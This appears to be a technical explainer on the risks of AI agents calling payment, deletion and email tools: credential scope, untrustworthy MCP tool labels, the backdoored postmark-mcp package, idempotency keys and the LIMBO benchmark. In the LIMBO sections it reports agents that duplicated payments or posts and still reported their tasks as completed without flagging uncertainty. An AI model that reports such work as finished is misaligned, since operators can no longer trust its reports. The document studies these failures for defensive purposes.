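The script would now stop before the first refund if it had the wrong credential. The payment and mail services need their own checks, because each has separate settings. Test databases often contain copies of real customer records, so a script that read the test copy but used the live payment account would pay out real money.

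Railway advises agents to choose the token with the narrowest scope that does the job. In that database, the account-closing script needs permission only to search for and delete customers in one region. Such a limit holds only if every service enforces it. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno et al., 2026) describes how, in October 2026, an internal Railway service accepted a credential intended only for software builds.

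An expiry date would make forgotten tokens like Crane's less dangerous, but it can also interrupt a long job. Railway's access tokens for apps last an hour. At one request per second, the script would reach about its 1,200th customer in that time, and the token might expire after the refund but before the deletion. The script would need a way to renew the token, or the company would have to run the script in batches.

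Even a short-lived credential that allows only deletion isn't enough to predict what a deletion will change. It limits which records the caller may delete, but the server's own rules may then change others. In PostgreSQL, cascading deletes bypass row security, so deleting a customer can also remove orders the caller isn't allowed to see. Similarly, deleting PocketOS's production volume would have made its backups unavailable even if the token had allowed nothing else, because Railway required no separate permission for them.

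## What tool descriptions and safety labels promise, and how often they are wrong

A reviewer who wants to know what `deleteCustomer` does can start with what the service publishes about it, which may include a request schema, an HTTP method, safety labels and a written description. These are quick to read, but the people who run the service write them, and often nobody checks them against the code.

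### What a schema fixes

An input schema is a machine-readable definition of the arguments a call accepts. The current MCP specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires one for every tool. The schema for `deleteCustomer` might require a text `id`. If a call omits the `id`, software can then reject it before any data changes.

A schema fixes the shape of a request but not its effect. The specification includes an example tool called `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a database query, both as text. Its schema accepts both a query that counts customers and one that deletes them. A tool may also have an output schema, which its results must follow, but that covers only the response.

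### Safe methods in HTTP

HTTP is the protocol that browsers and programs use to communicate with web servers. Every request has a method, such as GET, which retrieves data, or POST, which submits it. The HTTP standard classes GET as "safe", meaning that "the client does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server. The software consultancy thoughtbot quotes this definition from an earlier version of the standard, and the current version, RFC 9110 (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), keeps it.

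The definition covers what the client asks for, and the server is responsible for respecting it. Rose (2017), writing to the HTTP working group, pointed out that the standard leaves it to the client alone to judge whether a request is safe. The client can judge only its own request, because it cannot see what the server does.

For MCP tools, the HTTP method doesn't even distinguish reading from writing. An example in the July 2026 release post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog sends a search for otters as a POST request, and a deletion would be sent the same way.

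### How Google Web Accelerator deleted people's pages

In May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that made browsing feel faster by loading the pages behind links before the user clicked them. Following a link sends a GET request, so this should have been harmless. Within two days, customers of 37signals, a Chicago software company, reported that their pages had disappeared.

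37signals' applications used ordinary links for actions such as deleting a page. The company's president, Jason Fried, wrote in *Google Web Accelerator* (2005) that Google was "essentially clicking every link on the page". The accelerator also bypassed the "Are you sure?" prompts, which were scripts in the browser. 37signals blocked the accelerator within 30 minutes of finding the cause, according to *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* (Hicks, 2005).

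The links had caused little trouble before because search engines, which also follow links automatically, could not log in. Web Accelerator ran on the user's own computer and could read any page the user opened. *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* (Willison, 2005) notes that the standard did not strictly forbid such links, saying only that GET requests "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve. In the comments under Fried's post, the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson argued that many developers had thought a login page justified an exception.

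Marissa Mayer, Google's director of consumer web products, told Hicks that the accelerator skipped links with a question mark in the address, on the assumption that a link that deletes something would typically have one. She conceded that this might be wrong, and Fried conceded that deletions should technically use buttons. Nobody had acted maliciously, but the convention that GET requests are safe failed because a new program relied on it where developers had stopped following it. A reviewer who automatically approved every GET request in a plan would be relying on the same convention.

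### MCP's four hints

MCP has more specific labels. The author of a server can attach annotations to each tool, four of which describe its behaviour:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy data, not just add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
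| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems or people | True |

The defaults are cautious, so a client (the application that connects a model to the server) should assume that a tool without annotations can destroy data. But many servers have no annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults, according to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog.

Under the current specification, "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the documentation for one of the official programming kits, describes all annotations as hints that are not guaranteed to be faithful. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, most clients treat a server as trusted once someone has installed it. This makes the rule much weaker, because most annotations a client receives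 come from installed servers.

The designers disagreed about whether such labels were worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it cannot trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The designers compromised by calling the labels hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them. A company that writes its own MCP servers might reasonably skip the confirmation prompt for its read-only tools. The label is worth little on a tool from a stranger, since a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway. The blog post recommends network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee.

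A label written in good faith can still be too coarse, because it applies to a tool and not to a particular call. `execute_sql` has one set of labels for every query it could run, and Cloudflare's code-running tool has one set for every request the code could make. A careful author would mark both as destructive, so users would see a warning even before harmless calls. The Model Context Protocol group that works on annotations has not yet decided whether to add labels that change from call to call.

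Labels also describe each tool in isolation. Searching the customer database changes nothing and sending an email destroys nothing, but together they can send private data to an outsider. This risk is easier to spot when reviewing a code-based plan than when approving calls one at a time, because the code shows which results go into which later calls.

### Defining a wrong description

The written description covers much more than the labels. Shi and colleagues, who found mismatches in 9.93% of 19,200 tools, define a mismatch formally. Let Φ_claim be the functions that a tool's description claims and Φ_act the functions its code performs. Let Ψ_claim be the effects the description discloses and Ψ_act the effects the code has. The tool is inconsistent if

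(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

where ⊈ means "is not contained in". Functions have to match exactly, so claiming too much counts as a mismatch, as does claiming too little. For effects, only omissions count. A description may warn of an effect that never happens.

Shi and colleagues divide mismatches into seven types, which they illustrate with variations on a file-search tool:

| Type | Description | What the code does |
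|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | Search local files by name | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
| Undeclared resource use | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk first |
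| Undeclared change of state | Search local files by name | Also lets anyone change the folder |
| Undeclared data leak | Search local files by name | Also uploads the search term |

The search tool and the deletion tool in this table could have identical schemas, since both take a file name.

### How the checker works and how accurate it is

The checker reads the source code of MCP servers written in Python. For each tool, it collects the name, schema and description, then follows the tool's function calls up to three levels deep. It also lists calls that could have side effects, such as those that use the network or start other programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares the description with the code.

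The model gets two separate prompts, one to judge whether the description and code are consistent and the other to judge whether they are inconsistent. If the answers differ, it gets a third prompt to weigh both arguments. Using both prompts matters because the wording of the question strongly affects the answer. On real tools, the model missed more than half of the mismatches when asked to confirm consistency. When asked to look for inconsistency, it missed none, but about a fifth of the mismatches it reported were false. An AI reviewer of plans may well have the same bias, so its answer probably depends on whether it is asked to confirm that a plan is safe or to find what is wrong with it.

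Shi and colleagues measured the checker's accuracy by manually reviewing a sample of 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had passed. Eight of the flagged tools were consistent, and five of the passed tools were inconsistent. The checker's precision (the share of flagged tools that were inconsistent) was 192/200, or 96%. Its recall (the share of inconsistent tools that it flagged) was 192/197, or 97.5%. The best existing detection tool they tested for comparison found 90 of the 197.

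The recall figure is probably too flattering, because half of the sample consisted of flagged tools. In the full dataset, the checker flagged 1,907 tools and passed 15,123. If it wrongly passed 2.5% of them, as in the sample, it missed about 380 mismatches, while about 1,830 of the flagged tools were real ones. Its recall would then be

1,830 / (1,830 + 380) ≈ 83%

Five errors are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that the published rate is too low. The rate also depends on which tools are counted. Of the 19,200 tools, 2,170 had no description, so the checker could not assess them. It flagged 11.2% of the remaining 17,030, and adding the estimated misses would raise that figure to about 13%.

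### Which mismatches are most common

The tool's functions differed from the description in 75.2% of the cases. Overclaimed functions were the most common type of mismatch, at 35.4%. Many of these are probably features that a developer planned but never built, and an agent that calls such a tool may fail at its task.

Undeclared effects made up the other 24.8%, or about 470 tools, which is one in 36 of the tools the checker assessed. The real number is probably higher, because Shi and colleagues counted each tool only under its main type.

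Overclaiming can also be dangerous, because a reviewer who believes a tool's description might leave out a safeguard that the plan needs. One tool was described as asking the user for approval before submitting an order to a trading exchange, but its code submitted the order immediately. Another was described as running database queries "safely", but it ran any query and saved the changes.

Some undeclared effects are serious. A PDF converter that claimed to work locally uploaded the files to an outside service, and a tool for echoing messages added a secret key to each reply. Such cases may be malicious, or they may result from careless programming or outdated documentation.

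Thirty-five percent of the servers had at least one inconsistent tool. The 8% of servers with three or more inconsistent tools accounted for 60% of the cases. A reviewer who finds one wrong description therefore has good reason to distrust the others on that server.

### Why the audit needs source code

Shi and colleagues could compare descriptions with code because the developers had published their code. Many services are hosted, meaning the provider runs the code on its own servers and customers see only the tool's definition and responses.

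The checker tests whether a tool's description fits its published code, but that code often covers only part of what happens when the tool runs. Nearly half of the potentially risky calls that the checker listed (3,606 of 7,562) use the network, and the checker cannot follow them to the service at the other end. For example, it would probably pass an MCP tool described as "Delete a customer" whose code calls Stripe's deletion API, although the description leaves out that Stripe also cancels the customer's subscriptions.

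An audit can also go out of date. A tool definition in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) contains no version number or fingerprint of the tool's code. The specification allows a server to notify clients when its list of tools changes, but a provider can replace the code behind a tool without changing the list. A description that a reviewer approved may therefore later belong to different code.

### The postmark-mcp package

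Postmark sends emails for other companies' software. In September 2025, a developer with no connection to Postmark published a package called `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The package let AI systems send email through Postmark. According to the security company Koi, which discovered the attack, the developer had copied Postmark's code, and the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every email to an address the developer controlled.

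Koi found no other change in that version. If the account-closing script had used this package for `mail.send`, neither the line in the script nor the tool's description would have changed. Customers would still have received their farewell emails, and the script would have received no sign of a problem. A reviewer who read all the code of version 1.0.15 would have found nothing to object to.

Koi's estimates of the damage are less reliable. It warned of emails leaking "for months" and guessed that 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 messages a day through the package. But The Hacker News (2025) reported that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version only two days later, and that the package had 1,643 downloads in total. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm.

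Checking that a package comes from the company it names would have prevented this attack, but not every attack of this kind. In November 2025, a self-spreading program compromised an MCP server package published under the name of Postman, a different company, which makes API tools. The malicious code stole tokens, according to *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), an entry in OSV's public database of software vulnerabilities.

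### Pinning a version, and what hosted services allow

A company that runs a tool on its own machines can prevent unnoticed changes by pinning the tool, which means setting the installer to accept only one version. Pinning to 1.0.15 would have kept out the extra line in 1.0.16, which an installer set to always fetch the latest version would have included.

A version number is only a name that the publisher chooses. A digest is stronger, because it is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the contents of the package, and in practice any change to the contents produces a different one. The security company ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp* page, for example, offers a digest for version 1.0.18, which it also classified as malware. If h is the function that computes the digest, the installer accepts a package only when

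h(downloaded package) = h(reviewed package)

Pinning preserves whatever the reviewer approved, including mistakes. A company that had pinned 1.0.16 would have kept the backdoor, even after the developer deleted the package from npm. A pinned tool also misses security fixes until someone reviews and approves a newer version. Waiting before each update can help. The public warning in OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious release, so a company that adopted new versions only after two weeks would have avoided the backdoor. The package may also load other packages, which need their own pins.

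A customer of a hosted service doesn't have its code, so they can't compute a digest of it. A client can still compute a digest of the tool's definition and stop the plan if it changes. This check would catch a new parameter, a reworded description or an altered safety label, but it would have missed the change to `postmark-mcp`. The provider could publish a version number for its code, but the customer would have to trust that it was accurate. If the source code is available, the customer can run their own pinned copy of the MCP server.

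That copy may still depend on a hosted service. A pinned email tool sends each message through Postmark's servers, and Postmark can change the code on those servers without affecting the tool's digest.

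## Idempotency and the keys that make a retry safe

The account-closing script requests one refund per customer, but the payment service may receive the same request twice. The service then refunds the customer twice unless repeating the operation has no further effect or it detects the duplicate request.

### What idempotent means

Let f be the function that turns the remote state before a call into the state after it. The call is idempotent if, for every state s,

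f(f(s)) = f(s)

"Set the balance to $50" is idempotent because a second call leaves the balance at $50, but "subtract $50" is not, because two calls take $200 down to $100. If the account starts with $100, one call to either leaves $50, so a test that makes each call only once will not show the difference.

An idempotent call can still do serious damage. Deleting a record twice leaves the same state as deleting it once, but the record is still gone. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* lists `TerminateInstances`, which permanently shuts down rented servers, among the calls that are idempotent by default.

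The definition also covers only the state, so the response may differ from one call to the next. A second deletion may return a "not found" error, which would halt the account-closing script even though the database is as it should be.

The formula applies only if nothing else changes the state between the two calls. If another client makes a change g in between, f(g(f(s))) can differ from g(f(s)). This happened in Waldo and colleagues' directory example, where a retried removal deleted another client's new entry. Retrying "set the balance to $50" could also wipe out a deposit made between the calls.

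The script's four calls behave differently when repeated:

| Call | Idempotent? | Likely result of a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| `searchCustomers` | Yes, if it only reads | No change, though the list may differ |
| `refund` | Often not | A second payment |
| `deleteCustomer` | Usually | No further deletion, perhaps an error |
| `mail.send` | No | A second email |

Whether a refund is safe to retry depends on the service. If each refund is tied to a particular purchase, the service can refuse to refund that purchase again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tests AI agents on a simulated billing service where refunds are idempotent, for this reason or a similar one. The account-closing script instead sends an account and an amount, so a service that pays whatever amount is requested will pay again on a retry.

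### Where repeats come from

When a call times out, the request may never have reached the service, or the service may have carried it out but the reply was lost. The timeout looks the same in both cases. If the call was meant to pay a customer, giving up may leave the customer unpaid, and retrying may pay them twice.

An error message doesn't always mean that a request failed. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to treat the outcome of a request that returns status code 500, a general server error, as unknown. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment went through but returned a 500. In one run, the agent checked its payments and moved on to the next person. In another, it sent the money again before checking, so the first coworker received $400.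 The task's automatic scoring missed the mistake because it checked only who had been paid and whether each payment was $200.

The account-closing script contains no retry loop, but its requests may still be sent more than once. Stripe's client libraries can retry automatically, depending on the library, its version and its configuration. Message queues, which many services use to pass work between components, sometimes deliver a message twice. Systems that restart interrupted jobs may run some lines again. According to *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), an AI agent may also repeat a call because its context window (the text a model can take into account at once) no longer includes the first one.

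### At most once, at least once, exactly once

A caller that sends a request only once gets at-most-once behaviour, where the effect cannot occur twice but may not occur at all. A caller that keeps sending the request until it receives confirmation gets at-least-once behaviour, where the effect will eventually occur but may occur several times. Exactly-once behaviour means the effect occurs one time. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* describes the first two as relatively simple and exactly-once as more difficult.

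These terms are easy to misuse. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* covers a tool for long-running programs that records each completed step so that a restarted program can skip it. By default, the tool reruns an interrupted step. For card charges, AWS recommends turning off both this rerun and retries, and promises that the step then runs "exactly once end-to-end". But if the program crashes just before it sends the charge, the charge never happens, so the settings only guarantee that it happens at most once. The same settings on the refund line could leave a customer unpaid.

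An idempotency key lets the caller send a request many times while the server carries it out at most once. Li proves that a server that honours the key will carry out the request exactly once if the caller keeps resending it with the same key until an acknowledgement arrives.

### How an idempotency key works

The protocol has four steps:

1. The client creates a key for one intended action, such as refunding customer 4417, and sends it with the request.
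2. If the server has not seen the key, it carries out the request and stores the result with the key and a record of the request's parameters.
3. If the same key arrives again with the same parameters, the server returns the stored result without repeating the action.
4. If the key arrives with different parameters, the server refuses the request.

The refusal in step 4 catches a client that reuses a key by mistake. Without it, a request to refund a second customer could return the first customer's result.

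Stripe's two API versions handle repeated requests differently. In version 1, which includes most of its calls, Stripe saves the first response and returns it to every repeat, even if it was a 500 error (Stripe's *Idempotent requests*). If a refund request gets that error, the key prevents a second refund, but the developer has to look up whether the first one went through. Version 2 instead reruns failed requests and returns an updated response, according to Stripe's *API v2 overview*. Stripe keeps version 1 keys for at least 24 hours and recognises repeats in version 2 for 30 days.

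The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a common format. The latest draft, by Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, dates from 22 October 2026 and is not yet a standard. It recommends three error codes:

- 400 if a request lacks a required key
- 409 if the server is still working on an earlier request with the same key
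- 422 if the parameters have changed

The draft has not yet settled what a server should return for a repeated request. In *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, Jena and Dalal (2025) asked servers to return the original result, "success or an error", as Stripe's version 1 does. In the new draft, a year later, Jena and colleagues ask for a response consistent with the request having been completed as the user intended, which allows version 2's approach. They mark this wording as still open for discussion.

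### The refund line with and without a key

Suppose customer 4417 has a balance of $50, the payment service pays whatever amount the request specifies, and the client library retries after 30 seconds. The first reply is lost.

| Time | Event | Total paid without a key | Total paid with a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The script requests a $50 refund | $0 | $0 |
| 10:00:01 | The service pays the customer and replies, but the reply never arrives | $50 | $50 |
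| 10:00:30 | The library sends the same request again | $50 | $50 |
| 10:00:31 | The service handles the second request | $100 | $50 |
| 10:00:32 | The script receives a success message and deletes the customer | $100 | $50 |

The script receives one success message in both cases, so its own records would not show the overpayment. If the first request had been lost instead of the reply, the key would have first reached the service at 10:00:31, and the customer would have received $50 with or without it.

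### Keys that change between attempts

A key only works if every attempt sends the same one. A program that creates a random key inside its retry loop sends a new key each time, and the server treats each attempt as a new refund. Li saw agents make a similar mistake by adding "-retry1" to the original key.

Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, tested missing and changing keys by killing a payment program partway through and restarting it. The payment provider was a simple stand-in that stored keys for a set time. If the key was missing or newly generated, the provider charged the customer twice, even when set to keep keys forever.

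Computing the key from the request avoids randomness but introduces other problems. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, build theirs as

k = hash(agent, action, payload, time bucket)

where the payload is the content of the request and the time bucket is the period in which the client sends it. If each bucket lasts an hour, a refund sent at 10:59:50 and retried at 11:00:20 gets two different keys. An agent that rewords an email before resending it also changes the key.

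If an idempotency key leaves out the time and most of the payload, a new request can be mistaken for a retry. The framework in *Agent-First Tool API* computes keys from selected input fields and, by default, returns the earlier result when a key repeats within 24 hours. If those fields were the customer and the amount, a customer owed two separate $20 refunds on the same day would receive only one.

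Both errors come from using the wrong details to identify an action. *Mnemosyne* (2026) describes a system that checks AI-generated workflows and gives each payment obligation its own identity. In one example, an agent tries to pay a hotel deposit a second time, with a new key for the payment provider. The system blocks the payment because the deposit is already settled or in progress, whereas the provider would have charged the card because the key was new.

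### Keys that expire

A key also stops working once the server deletes it. If the account-closing script crashes at 6 p.m. on Friday and someone restarts it at 9 a.m. on Monday, a service that keeps keys for only 24 hours would pay the interrupted refund again. If a version 1 request is still unresolved after 24 hours, Stripe advises developers to find out what happened before retrying it with either the old key or a new one.

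Sharma works out how long a key must last for payment pipelines, which are programs that process a continuous stream of orders. A pipeline regularly saves its position at a checkpoint, and after a crash it repeats everything since the last one. The longest possible gap between the first and second processing of an order is

H = c + p + d + r + δ(d + r) + Λ

where

- c is the time between checkpoints and p the minimum pause between them;
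- d is the longest expected outage and r the restart delay;
- δ(d + r) is the time needed to work through the backlog;
- Λ is how late an order can arrive.

A key that lasts less than H can allow a double charge. In Sharma's example, a 45-minute outage gives an H of 1.54 hours, well within a 24-hour limit. Sharma sets δ to 1, so each extra hour of outage adds two hours to H, and an outage of about 12 hours would bring H to the 24-hour limit.

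These numbers are rarely in one place. Sharma generated 630 pipelines and wrote a program that found 305 timing problems in them. Finding 210 of those problems required information from three files, and no single file was enough to find more than 35. Since the pipelines are artificial, this doesn't show how common the problems are in real companies, but it suggests that a reviewer who sees only the program text would miss most of them.

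### Keys recorded apart from the effect

Even with a stable, long-lived key, a payment service can crash between paying the refund and recording the key. If it pays first, the retry matches no recorded key and the service pays the customer again. If it records the key first, the retry matches a key for a refund that was never paid, and the customer may get nothing.

AWS recommends recording the key and making the changes together, for example in a database transaction, which either completes entirely or changes nothing. This works for changes inside the service's own database, but a refund also moves money at a bank, and the transaction can't include the bank's records.

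The service therefore has to pass the key on, and the bank has to honour it. According to AWS, every service in the chain has this responsibility. If the payment service recognises repeated requests but sends refunds to the bank through a queue, and the queue delivers a message twice, the bank may pay the refund twice even though the script sent only one request.

### Checking a key in the program text

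A reviewer can see whether the refund line has a key and how the program creates it. A corrected line might look like this:

```
await payments.refund(
  { account: c.paymentId, amount: c.balance },
  { idempotencyKey: `dormant-2026-12-refund-${c.id}` }
);
```

The key identifies the round of closures, the action and the customer. It contains no clock time, random number or attempt count, so it stays the same if the script restarts. Without `c.id`, all customers would share one key. A service that compares parameters would reject the second customer's refund. One that doesn't might return the first customer's success message, and the script would then delete a customer who had received no refund.

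A random key can work equally well if the program saves it before the first attempt and reuses it for retries. Stripe and the IETF draft both suggest random keys. AWS's tool for long-running programs can save the key, and its code checker for Go reports keys created outside a recorded step.

The corrected line still has a flaw. If the script crashes after a refund and restarts, it searches again and reads the new balance, which may be zero. The request carries the old key with a different amount, so a service like Stripe's would refuse it and the script would stop. That is better than a second payment, but the customer's record stays in the database. The program should save the original amount along with the key.

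A reviewer should also check how the program handles these refusals. AWS suggests treating a duplicate-request error as success, because it usually means the first attempt worked. But in the IETF draft, a 409 means the first request is still in progress, so a script that treats it as success could delete a customer whose refund later fails.

Jena and colleagues warn that a client can't assume a server will honour a key unless it knows so in advance. The key's name and location also vary by service. PayPal takes it in a header called `PayPal-Request-Id`, and Square takes it in the body of the request. A key under the wrong name may have no effect, even though the code would still appear to make retries safe.

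Before approval, someone can test whether the service recognises a repeated key by sending the same refund twice with the same key in a test environment and counting the payments. Stripe also marks a replayed response with the header `Idempotent-Replayed: true`. The test would not show how long the service keeps the key, what happens if it crashes halfway through a refund, or whether the bank recognises repeats.

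## What AI agents do when a call gives no clear answer

Many services don't accept idempotency keys. If a call to one of them times out, the caller can only look for signs that it worked, usually by querying the service afterward, which is called a read-back. A read-back is reliable if the service has finished with the request, but it can be misleading if the request is still on its way.

Li tested how AI agents handle both cases. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on a simulated LinkedIn, and the call timed out. The agent listed the latest posts, saw no announcement, posted it again and reported the task as completed. The first request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, so the announcement appeared twice. A request that takes effect after the caller has stopped waiting for it is called a late commit. In another run with the same fault, GPT-6 Astra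 asked a human operator what had happened and finished with a single post.

### The LIMBO benchmark

Li's benchmark, LIMBO, simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Its tasks come from 12 templates, such as charging several customers for an invoice and then notifying the finance team. Each task ends with an instruction to do every action exactly once. Agents can also wait, ask a simulated operator for help, or list actions whose outcomes they are unsure of.

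LIMBO can inject 12 kinds of fault. Four are errors, such as a rate limit, where the service clearly did not carry out the request. The other eight hide information from the agent. For example, a timeout looks the same whether the request never ran, ran without the reply arriving, or will run later. A hidden ledger records every real effect, so the score doesn't depend on what the agent reports. A duplicate effect counts even if the agent later reverses it, because a customer who is refunded for a second charge was still charged twice.

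Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models. Some episodes used a minimal setup, and others used GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes or Codex CLI, which are production harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). The table shows how often agents in the minimal setup duplicated an action. It leaves out GPT-4.1, which completed only part of the test.

| Fault | What the agent sees | Duplicates, six frontier models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
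|---|---|---|---|
| The request succeeds but the reply is lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| The request succeeds but the service returns an error | Status code 500 | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivers the request twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models did well on lost replies because they nearly always checked before retrying. They still retried when needed, since agents completed 99% of the tasks in which the first request had never run.

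Checking whether a request had gone through before resending it didn't prevent duplicates when the original took effect late, because the check found nothing and the agent sent the request again. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a listing that takes a few minutes to show new entries. They waited out that delay but counted it from the timeout, when the original request had not yet taken effect. Among the frontier models, the duplicate rate in these cases ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

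When a call is delivered twice, the agent sees an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to do anything. All eight models scored 74% or 75%. The remaining quarter presumably consists of actions that are idempotent or accept an idempotency key.

Li also estimated how much of the variation in duplicates came from the model, the harness, and the tool's contract, meaning what the service promises about repeated requests and queries. The harness made almost no difference. For faults that a read-back can settle, the model accounted for 53% of the explained variation. For late commits and double deliveries, the contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%.

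### Why checking before retrying cannot always work

Li proves that no agent, however capable, can solve late commits by checking alone. Suppose the account-closing script's refund request times out, and the payment service accepts no key and pays every request it receives. Either the network lost the request and it will never run, or the request is stuck in a queue and will run three hours later.

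Suppose an agent's refund request has either been lost or been delayed for three hours. During those three hours, every query shows no refund in either case. An agent that always gets the customer paid must eventually resend a lost request, say within an hour. It sees exactly the same things when the request is only delayed, so it resends that one too. The original request then runs as well, and the customer receives two refunds.

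More precisely, let T be the longest the agent takes to finish the task in the first world, counted from the timeout. Let λ be the time a new refund takes to show up in queries, and δ the delay before the original request runs in the second world. The agent is certain to create a duplicate whenever

δ > T + λ

The proof uses only what the agent can observe, so better reasoning doesn't help. But it assumes the agent insists on finishing the task. An agent that stops and reports the refund as uncertain cannot pay twice, although the customer may go unpaid.

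A service can also remove the problem by offering stronger guarantees. If it guarantees that no request runs more than Δ after the timeout, the agent can wait for Δ + λ and then trust the read-back. If its status query shows pending requests as well as completed ones, the agent can tell a pending request from a lost one. The query would still miss a request that had not yet reached the service.

Li's other proof, about resending a request with the same idempotency key, holds whether or not the first request took effect, so the agent doesn't need to know whether it did.

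Retrying a call with the same key prevents duplicates only if the service reserves the key as soon as the first request arrives. Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, simulated a service that only checked whether a request with the same key had already finished. The first request passed the check but was then delayed. The retry also passed, because the first request hadn't finished, and took effect. The first request then took effect without a second check, creating a duplicate even though the caller had used its key correctly.

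### What keys and waiting achieve

In LIMBO's standard version, only two of the 11 types of action that are harmful to repeat accept a key. When Li reran the tasks with keys available for all 11, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents used the keys in 98% of episodes without any extra prompting. They created no duplicates in the 432 late-commit cases where they resent a request with its original key. Most of the remaining duplicates occurred because the agent sent its first attempt without a key, so adding one to the retry could not prevent a duplicate.

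Li also tested software that makes the agent wait before checking. Late requests always took 90 seconds in one version of the test and from 40 seconds to two hours in the other. The table shows the share of episodes in which every required effect happened exactly once, and the average simulated length of an episode.

| Method | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Minutes | Exactly once, varying delay | Minutes |
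|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 |
| Keys for every action | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |

Waiting two minutes works better than using keys if the delay is short and known, because agents sometimes omit the key. When the delay is unpredictable, even an hour's wait leaves duplicates in 16% of episodes. Li chose the range of delays, so this percentage would differ for a real service. Few services publish a maximum delay, so a caller usually can't tell how long to wait.

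### When being able to check makes things worse

Agents created fewer duplicates when they had no read-back, meaning no way to check whether an action had taken effect. Frontier models duplicated 13% of actions without a read-back, 28% when one was available and up to date, and 31% when it lagged behind. These figures pool several faults, including lost replies and late commits.

Agents usually checked whether a request had taken effect if they could, and they trusted an empty result even if the request was still on its way. If they couldn't check, they asked the operator in 87% of episodes. The operator took 15 simulated minutes to reply, by which time a request delayed by 90 seconds had already taken effect.

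This finding has limited scope because only one simulated service, the social network X, gave the agent no way to read back what a call had changed, and because the operator could see what had really happened and always told the truth. An operator at a real company might run the same misleading query as the agent.

A safety feature had a similar effect on GPT-6 Sol. Li added software that checked whether an earlier call had taken effect before allowing a retry, and told the model about this check. On late commits, the model then asked the operator in 3% of episodes, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The model seems to have relied on the added check, which couldn't detect late commits either.

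Automatic retries by client software did more damage. When Li made the software resend failed requests without notifying the model, the share of episodes with exactly the right effects fell from 72% to 50%. Each time a reply was lost, the software duplicated the request before the model could check whether the original had worked.

Agents rarely flagged their mistakes. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes produced a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. A reviewer checking whether an earlier run paid anyone twice should therefore use the payment service's records, not the agent's report.

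LIMBO's rates measure what happens after a fault, not how often real services lose replies or carry out requests late. All the services are simulated, and the tasks share 12 templates, so the episodes are less varied than their number suggests. Li preregistered the main hypotheses before the experiments began, but several of the most useful analyses came later, including the tests of waiting and the separate estimates for faults that a read-back can and cannot settle. The proof doesn't depend on any of these results.

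The instruction to do everything exactly once probably made the agents more careful than usual. When Li removed it, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a read-back can settle and from 58% to 71% for late commits.

### Software that checks for the agent

Mansoor and colleagues wrapped each tool call in software that checks whether an action has already happened before allowing a retry. They tested this wrapper with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks: activating a customer account and recording an invoice. At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second.

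The comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the unwrapped agent had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. When Li tested a similar wrapper on four models in LIMBO, the share of exactly-once episodes changed by at most three percentage points for any model. Capable models already check before retrying, and the wrapper detects late requests no better than they do.

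In a smaller test, Mansoor and colleagues also tried a version that checked but never retried. Its completion rate was about 80%, compared with 72% for the full wrapper, and it produced fewer duplicates (20% against 28%). The test covered only one task at one fault level, so the differences may be due to chance.

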